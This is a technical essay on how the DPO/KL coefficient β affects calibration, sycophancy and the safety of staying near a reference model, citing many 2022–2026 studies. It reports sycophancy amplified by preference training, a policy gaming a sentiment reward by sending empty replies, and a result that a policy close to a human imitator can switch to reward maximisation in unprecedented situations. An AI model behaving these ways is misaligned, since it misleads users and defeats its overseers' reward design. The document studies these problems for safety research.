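For calibration, the reward difference between two answers, divided by β, must equal the strength of the labels as evidence of truth. With more than two answers, this must hold for every pair of answers. A single β(x) can satisfy that condition only if the reward differences are proportional to the strengths of the evidence.

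Suppose each question gets one label, from an annotator who picks the right answer 75% of the time regardless of the probabilities the reference model assigns. A preference of 75% corresponds to a reward difference of ln 3. At β = 1, a label for A triples its odds from 7:3 to 7:1, giving A a probability of 87.5%, in agreement with Bayes' rule. At β = 0.1, the same label is counted ten times and A's probability rises to 99.999%, which would be the right confidence after ten independent labels, all in favour of A.

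Annotators of this quality will favour A on 60% of the questions and B on the other 40%. Counting both cases gives the calibration of the whole set:

| β | Probability of A after a label for A | Probability of A after a label for B | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74.4% | 65.2% | 70% | 0.16 |
| 1 | 87.5% | 43.8% | 75% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 99.999% | 0.004% | 75% | 0.25 |

Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 doesn't change which answer the model ranks highest, so accuracy stays at 75% while confidence rises to nearly 100%. A β of 5 also miscalibrates the model, because it gives good evidence too little weight. Staying closer to a calibrated reference therefore doesn't guarantee calibration on questions where the labels add new information.

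The analysis so far treats the 75% preference as a single label that has a 75% chance of being right. If 100 annotators split 75 to 25 and made their errors independently, their labels would multiply the odds of A by 3⁵⁰, and the calibrated β would be 0.02. If all 100 had consulted the same website, their labels might provide no more evidence than one label. The Bradley–Terry reward difference is ln 3 in both cases, so a developer who wants a calibrated β(x) has to find out how often the labels are right, for instance by checking a sample against known answers.

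### One temperature and two coefficients

The standard fix for an overconfident model is temperature correction, also called temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant T after training. When there are two answers, this divides their log-odds by T. A T above 1 makes the model less confident.

Suppose that two questions have the same 70% reference and the same label for A, but the developer trained the model on one at β = 1 and on the other at β = 0.1. The model's log-odds are 1.95 on the first and 11.83 on the second. The correct value for both is 1.95, so the first answer is correct at T = 1 and the second at T = 6.1. Applying T = 6.1 to both would cut the first answer, which was already well calibrated, from 87.5% to 58%, so no single temperature corrects both.

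A single temperature can fail to calibrate the answers even when β is the same everywhere, because it shrinks the reference's log-odds along with the overcounted evidence. At β = 0.1, a question whose label went against the reference has log-odds of −10.14 but should have −0.25, so correcting it requires T = 40. A single temperature works exactly only where the reference gives even odds, in which case T = 1/β.

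The exact correction uses the reference:

$$\pi_{\text{cal}}(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi^*(y|x)^{\,\beta(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^{\,1-\beta(x)}$$

This is the mixture that ε-DPO uses to estimate a model at another β, here set to recover the posterior at β = 1. It undoes the overcounting and leaves the prior unchanged. It needs a value of β(x) for each new question, so β must come from a rule based on the prompt rather than on a labelled pair. It also assumes that training reached the posterior.

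### Labels that carry no news about the truth

If annotators prefer an assertive answer equally often whether it is right or wrong, their preference is not evidence that the answer is right. The right-hand side of the calibration condition is then zero, and any reward difference miscalibrates the model at every finite β. For example, if 75% of annotators preferred answer A for its tone, the model's probability of giving A would rise from 70% to 87.5% at β = 1, but A would still be right only 70% of the time. Typicality bias breaks the condition differently, by making the labels partly repeat information already in the reference model.

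Reward models respond to tone. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) scored expressions of certainty with OpenAssistant's reward model. Plain statements scored highest, averaging 4.03, followed by emphatic ones at 0.82 and hedged ones at −1.86. If these scores are read as Bradley–Terry rewards, the gap between plain and hedged wording implies a 99.7% preference for the plain version. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found a more general bias in reward models towards high-confidence responses, whether or not they were correct. Such biases first affect the confidence a model states, and adjusting the temperature does little to correct this. Even at the maximum temperature, the models in *Relying on the Unreliable* produced emphatic wording more readily than hedges.

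Accurate labels can also cause overconfidence. Most calibration tests use questions that were not in the preference data. Any loss of calibration on those questions must come from how the network generalizes from the labelled ones.

Suppose the network can't tell a group of questions apart, beyond knowing that A-type answers are right on 70% of them. The reference already gives A 70%. If every preference pair sets the right answer against the wrong one, 70% of the pairs favour A, and DPO's optimum has log-odds of

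$$\ln\tfrac{7}{3}+\tfrac{1}{\beta}\ln\tfrac{7}{3}$$

At β = 1 this gives A a probability of 84%, and at β = 0.05 nearly 100%. Every label was correct, but together they contained only information that was already in the reference model. On new questions of this kind, only a very high β would keep the model calibrated. Supervised fine-tuning on the same correct answers leaves A at 70%, because its loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the observed frequency.

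*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) made this comparison by training Qwen3-4B on identical data with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and DPO at β = 0.05. For classification tasks, DPO's preferred response was the correct label and its rejected response was a random wrong label. Supervised fine-tuning produced well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO made calibration worse. The paper attributes this to reward exploitation, but the calculation above shows that DPO's loss is enough to produce it.

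### Preference collapse and preference matching

When a question has no right answer, the natural target is the distribution of people's preferences. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that the posterior reproduces a reward model's preferences only when β = 1 and the reference gives every response the same probability. Any other reference skews the result toward the responses it favors, and a lower β concentrates it on the responses with the highest reward. They call the extreme case, in which minority preferences almost disappear, preference collapse.

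Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with the logarithm of the model's own probability:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)-\log\pi(y|x)\big]\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi^*(y|x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{r(x,y')}}$$

In the terms of Soft Preference Learning, suppose the preference evidence has an exponent of one and the reference model has an exponent of zero. If people prefer one response to another 75 to 25, the trained model then gives the two responses probabilities in the same ratio.

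Dropping the reference model leads to gibberish again, because a uniform prior favours it. When the researchers trained the small model OPT-1.3B this way, its perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 under the usual KL penalty. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is per token. The researchers therefore restricted preference matching to responses that are reasonably probable under the reference model and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

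To test this version, they measured the KL divergence between the trained model's and the reward model's preferences over pairs of responses. It fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The method also lengthened Llama's responses from an average of 108 tokens to 254.

Matching preferences and tracking the truth are different goals. In the 70% example, a preference-matched model gives A 75% because it ignores the reference's information, while combining the reference with the label gives 87.5%. Xiao and colleagues treat the reference's influence as a bias. That is reasonable for matters of taste, where the reference's odds may reflect little more than length or frequency, but on factual questions those odds contain knowledge. A developer might want the reference's exponent to be near one for facts and near zero for opinions, which varying β(x) can't provide.

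### Calibration before and after post-training

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) drew wide attention to the problem by publishing calibration curves from before and after post-training. The pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but post-training weakened this match considerably. The model's knowledge hardly changed, as shown by its average score on a set of multiple-choice exams, which was 73.7% before post-training and 74.0% after. Overcounting predicts worse calibration at the same accuracy, although other causes could produce it too.

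Kadavath and colleagues reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that a model trained with RLHF looked badly miscalibrated, but that using a temperature of 2.5 for every test largely fixed this. Where the reference model gives even odds, needing that temperature would correspond to the trained model counting the evidence two and a half times. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

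Recent open models show the same loss. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested base and post-trained versions of six models on MMLU. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five such pairs on 22,267 factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA, which models answer in their own words.

| Model | Questions | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
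|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | MMLU | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | MMLU | 0.043 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | MMLU | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | MMLU | 0.062 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | MMLU | 0.103 | 0.245 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PopQA, TriviaQA | 0.018 | 0.262 |
| Qwen3 8B | PopQA, TriviaQA | 0.042 | 0.400 |
| Qwen3 14B | PopQA, TriviaQA | 0.066 | 0.371 |
| Mistral 7B | PopQA, TriviaQA | 0.097 | 0.378 |
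| Mistral Nemo 12B | PopQA, TriviaQA | 0.017 | 0.264 |

The prompt format explains a small part of the MMLU results. On average, post-training alone raised ECE by 0.13, and putting the question in chat format added another 0.03.

Huang and colleagues also counted wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence, and found 10 to 35 times as many after post-training. Their measure of confidence, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, probably inflates this figure. An answer whose first token has a probability of 50% and whose other tokens are certain scores 71% if it has two tokens and 93% if it has ten. A chat model that answers in a full sentence will look more confident for that reason alone. When they gave three of the post-trained models the same bare prompts as the base models, they still found 4 to 14 times as many.

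These comparisons cover all of post-training, including supervised fine-tuning and, for some models, reinforcement learning on checkable problems. They show that calibration gets worse, but they can't show how much of the decline a KL coefficient caused.

The evidence on stated confidence conflicts. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that GPT-4's stated probabilities were better calibrated than its answer probabilities, even after temperature correction. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' tests, the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.17 for answer probabilities and 0.51 for stated percentages. Their test was harder because they asked the model about each of the four options separately, including the wrong ones, so the stated percentages didn't have to add up to 100%.

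### Restoring calibration

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, argue that preference collapse carries over to multiple-choice tests, where the model settles on one option whether or not it is right. To correct this, they apply further supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 questions with correct answers, drawn from MMLU, MedMCQA (medical exams) and OpenBookQA (elementary science). On held-out questions from the same datasets, this cut the expected calibration error of four preference-trained models from 0.14–0.20 to 0.02–0.07. Temperature correction reduced it to 0.06–0.11.

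Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) couldn't match that result in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, although the two teams overlap and used the same four models. In their experiment, this fine-tuning left ECE at about 0.24. The question mix and training settings differed, so the method may be sensitive to both.

They mainly wanted to know whether a correction carries over to a new domain, so they fitted each method on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and tested it on multiple-choice questions. Their own method, CALM, trains the model while adjusting a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary to make predictions less concentrated.

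| Model | Preference-trained | Temperature | Calibration-aware fine-tuning | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tülu) | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.171 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.175 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.181 | 0.088 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.204 | 0.082 |

When Jin and colleagues fitted the temperature on multiple-choice questions instead, all four models' calibration error fell below 0.06. Fitting it on Alpaca made two of them worse. Training may have overcounted the evidence more in some domains than in others, but the change in answer format could also explain the difference. CALM transferred better, but it lowered Mistral's accuracy from 59.8% to 51.6%.

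A low ECE can also be misleading. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence on every question has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) found that temperature correction sometimes achieves a low ECE similarly, by squeezing stated confidence into a narrow range.

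*Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) replaces the single temperature with one that adapts to the input, as uneven overcounting would require. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses the pretrained model's confidence to recalibrate its post-trained version without labelled answers. The exact correction derived above similarly relies on the reference. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) adds calibration objectives to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. An equal mix of one objective for groups of responses and one for single responses gave an ECE of 0.128, while the group objective alone gave 0.209 at about the same accuracy.

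### Experiments that change β

Huang and colleagues provide a direct test of a global β. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO on 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs for one pass and tested it on their 22,267 questions:

| Model | ECE | Wrong answers with at least 95% confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.357 | 1,615 | 47.8% |
| β = 0.2 | 0.370 | 1,595 | 47.4% |
| β = 0.1 | 0.377 | 1,630 | 47.2% |
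| β = 0.05 | 0.389 | 1,701 | 46.8% |

A lower β made calibration worse, as expected for new questions on which the labels add no information that the reference lacks. Raising β from 0.05 to 0.2 removed about 60% of the increase in ECE. But the whole range of ECE across β values is small compared with the model's initial 0.357. The reference had been through post-training and was badly miscalibrated, so the experiment can't test the calibration condition, which assumes a calibrated reference.

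Training length mattered more than β. With β fixed, ECE rose from 0.282 after one pass to 0.410 after ten, which is consistent with DPO having an infinite target on pairs with a single label. The one-pass figure doesn't match the 0.377 in the sweep, so only comparisons within each set of results are safe.

Their remedy caps the margin at a level that depends on the prompt:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\min(\beta\Delta,\;M(x))\big),\qquad M(x)=3.8\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{H(x)}{\log k}\Big)$$

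H(x) is the entropy of the reference model's first-token distribution, and k is the vocabulary size. Once βΔ reaches the cap, the preference pair stops contributing to the update. After ten passes, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.363 with the cap and 0.410 without it. The cap varies only slightly between prompts. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, an entropy of 1 nat lowers it from 3.8 to 3.45. In a pilot on 2,000 questions, ECE was 0.360 for ordinary DPO, 0.343 with a fixed cap, and between 0.336 and 0.345 for nine versions of the varying cap. Nearly all of the benefit seems to come from having a cap rather than from varying it by prompt.

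*TUR-DPO* (2026) comes closer to a per-example method because it weights each update by the pair's uncertainty. Average ECE was 0.112 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.101 after DPO and 0.087 with the weights. The improvement under DPO doesn't contradict the other studies, because the confidence scores here came from a verifier and a judge, while the other studies used the model's own answer probabilities.

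None of these experiments varied β across examples, so only the derivation supports the calibration condition for a per-example coefficient. A test could start from a calibrated reference and randomly assign β = 1 to some topics and β = 0.1 to others, using labels of known reliability. After training, researchers would fit a separate temperature to held-out questions from each group of topics. If β sets how many times the evidence counts, the low-β topics should need a much higher temperature. Mixing the trained model with the reference in proportion to β(x) should also bring the two groups closer in calibration than any shared temperature could. If both groups need about the same temperature, the overconfidence comes from something shared across the whole run, such as its length or the style of its labels.

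## Deference to the reference model, annotators and users

A trained model can simultaneously defer to the reference model by keeping its odds between responses, to annotators by following their labels, and to the user by adopting a belief the user has expressed. Raising β(x) gives more weight to the reference model and less to the annotators' labels. Its effect on deference to users depends on how often the reference model's responses agree with users and on whether annotators reward agreement.

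Suppose a user states a false belief and 20% of the reference model's responses agree with it. Annotators prefer an agreeing response to a correction 62% of the time, which gives agreement 0.5 extra reward. The posterior odds of agreement are the reference model's odds, 1 to 4, multiplied by exp(0.5/β). The table also shows the result if a developer removes or reverses the extra reward.

| β | Agreement earns 0.5 more | Equal rewards | Correction earns 0.5 more |
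|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 20% | 18% |
| 1 | 29% | 20% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 97% | 20% | 0.2% |

At β = 0.1, the model agrees with users far more often than either the reference model or the annotators' preferences would suggest, because training counts the same preference ten times. A higher β limits this increase but can't bring agreement below the reference model's 20%. Correcting the reward can lower agreement below 20%, and a low β then helps.

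### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general condition. (Their β is the reciprocal of the one used here, so the formulas below are converted.) Let A be 1 if a response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Under the posterior, the rate of agreement is the reference's average of A·exp(r/β), divided by Z(x). Subtracting the reference's own rate, p, leaves a covariance:

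$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A]-p=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(A,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)}=\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z(x)}$$

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference's agreeing responses, and m₀ is the same average over its other responses. Agreement rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

When β is high, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the probability of agreement changes by approximately p(1 − p)/β times the gap in average reward. It rises if agreeing responses have the higher average reward. When β is low, a few responses with very high rewards can dominate m₁ or m₀ and reverse the direction of the change. Suppose every agreeing response has a reward of 1, while a tenth of the corrections have a reward of 2 and the rest have 0. Agreeing responses have the higher average reward, and at β = 1 agreement rises from the reference model's 20% to 29%. Below about β = 0.46, agreement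 is less likely than under the reference model, and at β = 0.1 it falls to 0.01%. On a prompt like this, a developer who raised β from 0.1 to 1 as a precaution would make the model more sycophantic.

Shapira and colleagues point out that the factor p(1 − p) protects what the reference knows confidently. If the reference almost never agrees with the false belief, training has little agreement to amplify. This protection weakens as β falls, because Z(x) also depends on p. With p = 0.1% and the same 0.5 reward for agreement, the agreement rate rises only to 0.16% at β = 1, but to 13% at β = 0.1 and 96% at β = 0.05. The reference must also stay confident after reading the user's opinion, not just when answering a neutral question.

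### Where the reward gap comes from

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting responses equals the average log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing one. This gap can be negative even when annotators prefer agreement in most comparisons. If 90% of agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time and the rest beat it 1% of the time, agreeing responses win 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are −0.09.

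Shapira and colleagues suggest that annotators might favour agreement because a supportive answer feels better or because they share the user's misconception. Based on the second reason, they conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses. They did not test this, but it would be fairly easy to test by giving the same pairs to independent annotators.

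One experiment measured reward gaps on factual questions to which a user's mistaken belief or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" had been added. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to correct errors. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The proportion was similar for three reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

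They next sampled N responses to each prompt from a supervised fine-tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward. As N grew, sycophancy increased on prompts with a positive gap and decreased on prompts with a negative one, as the theory predicts. The experiment varied N, not β, so it tests optimisation pressure in general. The different instructions may also have changed the tone of the responses, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment, so some of the measured gap could reflect a preference for encouraging language.

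Even taken at face value, the result doesn't support a high β on every prompt that contains a false belief. On most such prompts, correcting the belief earned a higher average reward than agreeing with it, so keeping the model closer to the reference would usually preserve agreement that training could have removed.

### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

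$$\lambda^*(x)=\max\Big\{0,\;\beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\}$$

In the opening example, the penalty is 0.5 at every β, which exactly cancels the extra reward. The resulting policy is the closest to the ordinary posterior, in KL divergence, among policies that agree no more often than the reference. An extremely high β would also hold agreement at 20%, but it would prevent the model from learning anything else on that prompt. With the penalty, the model can still learn to prefer a clear correction to a confusing one.

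The minimal penalty brings agreement back down to the reference model's rate, but no lower. A penalty of 1 in the same example would produce the last column of the table. Either penalty requires a way to detect agreement and to recognise which beliefs are false, since penalising all agreement would teach the model to contradict users who are right. The model could also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for instance by replacing open agreement with selective framing. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy when a reward model chose among several responses.

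### Agreement that the reference already has

The reference model's own rate of sycophancy matters because the fine-tuned models used as references are often sycophantic. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, the Perez tests measure agreement with a user's opinions, and ELEPHANT measures behaviour such as excessive validation of the user.

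| Test | Model | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Preference-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
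| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. When a reference agrees with users' opinions 92% of the time, deferring to it mostly means deferring to the user. But annotators may still be partly responsible, because their bias could have reached the reference through the fine-tuning data. Yang and colleagues note that much of this data came from frontier models that had been through preference training.

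Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger effect in OLMo 3 7B, one of the same models. They asked it multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly, then challenged its answers in 11 ways. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after fine-tuning and 32% after DPO. Starting from correct answers helps to separate deference from ignorance. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) makes the same distinction by keeping only facts that a model judges correctly. Both sycophancy studies found that DPO made OLMo 3 more sycophantic and Tülu 3 slightly less so on such challenges, but the size of the effect depends on the test.

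The preference pairs did not favour agreement. An AI judge found it in 5.9% of preferred responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one of the two responses endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred response just 10.6% of the time. The preferred and rejected responses differed in which model wrote them. In half of the main dataset, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred response and Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one, and the larger model is 22.5 times as sycophantic. Training on this half alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and reversing the labels cut it to 0.6%.

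The covariance theorem still holds here, because it applies to whatever reward the model has on a given prompt. But the explanation based on annotators choosing agreement doesn't fit. Through DPO, the model seems to have learned the general difference between the two writers and applied it to prompts outside the data. A rule that looked for sycophantic pairs and changed their β would find almost none. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 pairs selected by an attribution method, and sycophancy barely changed, but reversing the labels moved the sycophancy rate from far above the reference model's to far below it.

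### DualLoop-DPO

One dynamic-β method has been compared with others on both sycophancy and safety. Chai (2026), in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, proposes DualLoop-DPO, which adjusts β through two feedback loops. The fast loop responds to the entropy H̃ of the current batch, and the slow loop responds to a running average of the KL divergence:

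$$\beta=\beta_{\text{base}}\,(1+4\tilde H),\qquad \beta_{\text{base}}\leftarrow\beta_{\text{base}}\exp\Big(0.01\cdot\frac{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}-0.04}{0.04}\Big)$$

With H̃ = 0.5, the fast loop triples β to learn more from uncertain batches, since the DPO gradient at small margins is proportional to β. This increase is not intended as deference to the reference. The slow loop raises the base value when the model has drifted too far, which is the usual reason for a higher β. But at small margins, a higher β also strengthens each push away from the reference, so the slow loop could initially increase the drift it is meant to limit.

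Chai trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 120 steps on about 300 UltraFeedback pairs. The comparisons included DPO with a fixed β and DPO with a β that followed a preset schedule. Two AI judges compared responses to 200 prompts from each test set, and the table gives DualLoop-DPO's win rates:

| Test prompts | Against the starting model | Against fixed β | Against scheduled β |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 87.0% | 86.3% | 86.0% |
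| HelpSteer2 (helpfulness) | 84.8% | 86.0% | 85.8% |
| Sycophancy-Eval | 77.0% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Anthropic HH (safety) | 30.5% | 83.3% | 79.8% |

The method won 91% of comparisons against β-DPO and ε-DPO on UltraFeedback when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, but only 64% when Gemini 2.0 Flash was. Removing the fast loop lowered the UltraFeedback win rate from 86% to 80%, so most of the reported advantage didn't depend on the response to uncertainty.

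The size of that advantage is doubtful. In an earlier test on 50 prompts, DPO with β fixed at 0.2 beat the starting model 92% of the time according to one judge and 84% according to the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a method that beats this version 86% of the time should beat the starting model about 98% of the time, but the observed rate was 87%. The training runs used one random seed. On Sycophancy-Eval, the judges chose the response that was "more truthful and less sycophantic", so a more accurate answer could win even if the model deferred to users just as readily.

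On the safety prompts, every DPO variant did worse than the starting model, which was also the reference, though DualLoop-DPO declined the least. More deference to the reference would have helped here, but the training pairs came from a general instruction dataset, and controlling KL on those pairs did not preserve the reference's behaviour on safety prompts. Chai suggests using several training objectives or better safety data.

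### A reference that imitates trusted people

Deferring to the reference model can also be unsafe. Developers often trust it because it imitates people who behave acceptably, but a policy can stay close to an imitator and still do things those people would never do. Suppose a person never takes some action X, and an imitator gives X a probability of 1%. The KL divergence from the person to the imitator is only 0.01 nats. A trained model that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the person.

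Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, prove that the problem can be much worse in new situations. Their imitator is an ideal Bayesian that considers every computable explanation of the human data and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that predicts the human's behaviour well, another could make the same predictions until some unprecedented event occurs and then switch to maximising reward. No data can distinguish the two, since the event has never happened.

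If the switch takes L extra bits to describe, the second program has 2⁻ᴸ times the weight of the first. The imitator therefore assigns the reward-maximising behaviour a probability of at least about 2⁻ᴸ, so a policy that adopts this behaviour has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about L·ln 2 nats. L is the number of bits needed to describe the reward function, the event and a number related to the level of reward sought, plus a constant. It doesn't grow with how long the behaviour lasts. More human data makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

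With L = 20, the KL divergence is about 14 nats. At β = 0.1, this is a penalty of 1.4 units of reward, so if the switch earned an extra 0.1 per reply, it would offset the penalty after 14 replies. Any fixed β is too low if the behaviour can continue for long enough. Raising β(x) in unfamiliar situations would increase the penalty, but the developer would have to recognise those situations in advance.

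Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model. The pretrained model Mixtral-8x7B played a student, and a second policy that started from it played the teacher. The teacher earned reward when a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as positive. The researchers limited the total KL for each 256-token conversation instead of using the usual penalty, because with a constant coefficient, either the penalty had no effect or the policy failed to learn.

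With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then did the same, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies, after which more empty replies were predictable. With 10 nats, the teacher did this only part of the time. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's teaching in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat policy and 89% with the 20-nat policy. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty replies were at least as frequent, although the KL per token was lower.

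A budget of 10 nats allows a policy to always do something that the reference does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that silent teachers are even that common in the training data, but they did not measure this. Mixtral is also far from an ideal Bayesian imitator. The experiment shows that a policy can amplify a simple pattern in its reference with little KL divergence. It doesn't confirm the theorem's further claim that reward-maximising behaviour is simple enough to require little divergence.

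### An imitator that asks for help

The remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose changes the reference. An ordinary imitator averages over the explanations that fit the human data. Their pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible explanation assigns to it. Suppose three explanations remain plausible:

| Action | First | Second | Third | Pessimistic imitator |
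|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 60% | 65% | 60% |
| B | 30% | 39% | 33% | 30% |
| X | 0% | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 10% |

The lowest probabilities add up to 90%, and the imitator asks a person for help the remaining 10% of the time. If the true description of the human is among the plausible explanations, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the human would. The KL divergence from the pessimistic imitator is then at least as large as the divergence from the human, so a limit on the first also limits the second. If the human never does X, any policy with a finite KL never does X.

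An ordinary reference model combines two meanings of a small probability. A 1% chance of X could mean that people do X once in a hundred times, or that the imitator isn't sure whether they ever do it. The KL coefficient β applies equally to both cases, whereas the pessimistic imitator separates them and defers to a person in the second. It asks less often over time, since the sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking is finite.

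Nobody has yet built a practical version for language models. Exact pessimistic imitation is impossible to compute. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend substituting an ensemble of models where a mistake could be catastrophic, because every model in it might miss the right explanation. The method also needs someone available to answer, and staying close to human behaviour limits how far a system can surpass it.

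### References that are too confident

A reference can also fail by ruling out too much. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied simulated robots whose reference policies came from a few expert demonstrations. The reference should have been uncertain about what the expert would do in states unlike the demonstrations, but the neural networks predicted actions there with almost no variance.

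For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, the KL divergence is the squared difference between their means divided by 2σ². If the policy's average action differs from the reference's by 0.1, the KL is 0.5 nats at σ = 0.1 and 50 nats at σ = 0.01. The penalty therefore pulls the policy hardest towards the reference where the reference's variance is misleadingly small. When the researchers kept the reference's average actions fixed and reduced only its variance, gradients grew sharply and learning slowed or collapsed.

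Neither setting a minimum variance nor using ensembles solved the problem. On a task where a robot hand opens a door, policies succeeded at most 20% of the time when neural networks estimated the variances. When the average actions stayed the same but the variances came from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain away from its data, success rose to nearly 100%. Rudner and colleagues worked with continuous robot actions, so their remedy doesn't apply directly to text, but post-trained language models probably face the same underlying risk because they are often overconfident.

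Rules that raise β where the reference has low entropy would make this failure worse. The two problems with imitation also require opposite adjustments. In an unfamiliar situation, raising β increases the penalty for exploiting a reference that allows too much, while lowering it reduces the penalty for departing from one that allows too little. A developer therefore can't tell which way to move β just from knowing that a situation is unfamiliar.

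### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Even a trustworthy reference offers little protection if the reward can be wrong by enormous amounts. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the reward as a response's true value plus an error, and shows that the outcome depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. With heavy-tailed rewards, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference, while their true value stays about the same as the reference's.

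A policy can raise its average reward with little KL divergence by very rarely producing an extremely high-reward response. Suppose the reference model exceeds a reward of t with probability 1/t³, for t of at least 1. A policy that raises the probability of exceeding 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand increases its average reward by about 1.5, at a KL of 0.013 nats. If it instead raises the probability of exceeding one million to one in a million, the average reward increases by the same amount, at a KL of less than 0.0001 nats.

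In such a case there is no posterior, because the normalising constant Z(x) is infinite at every β. Real responses have limited length, so Z(x) is technically finite, but the most extreme errors can still dominate it. Bounding the reward removes the problem mathematically, and raising β(x) is no substitute. But when large values are real, a bound can hide the differences between them. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system that would stop distinguishing large losses from enormous ones.

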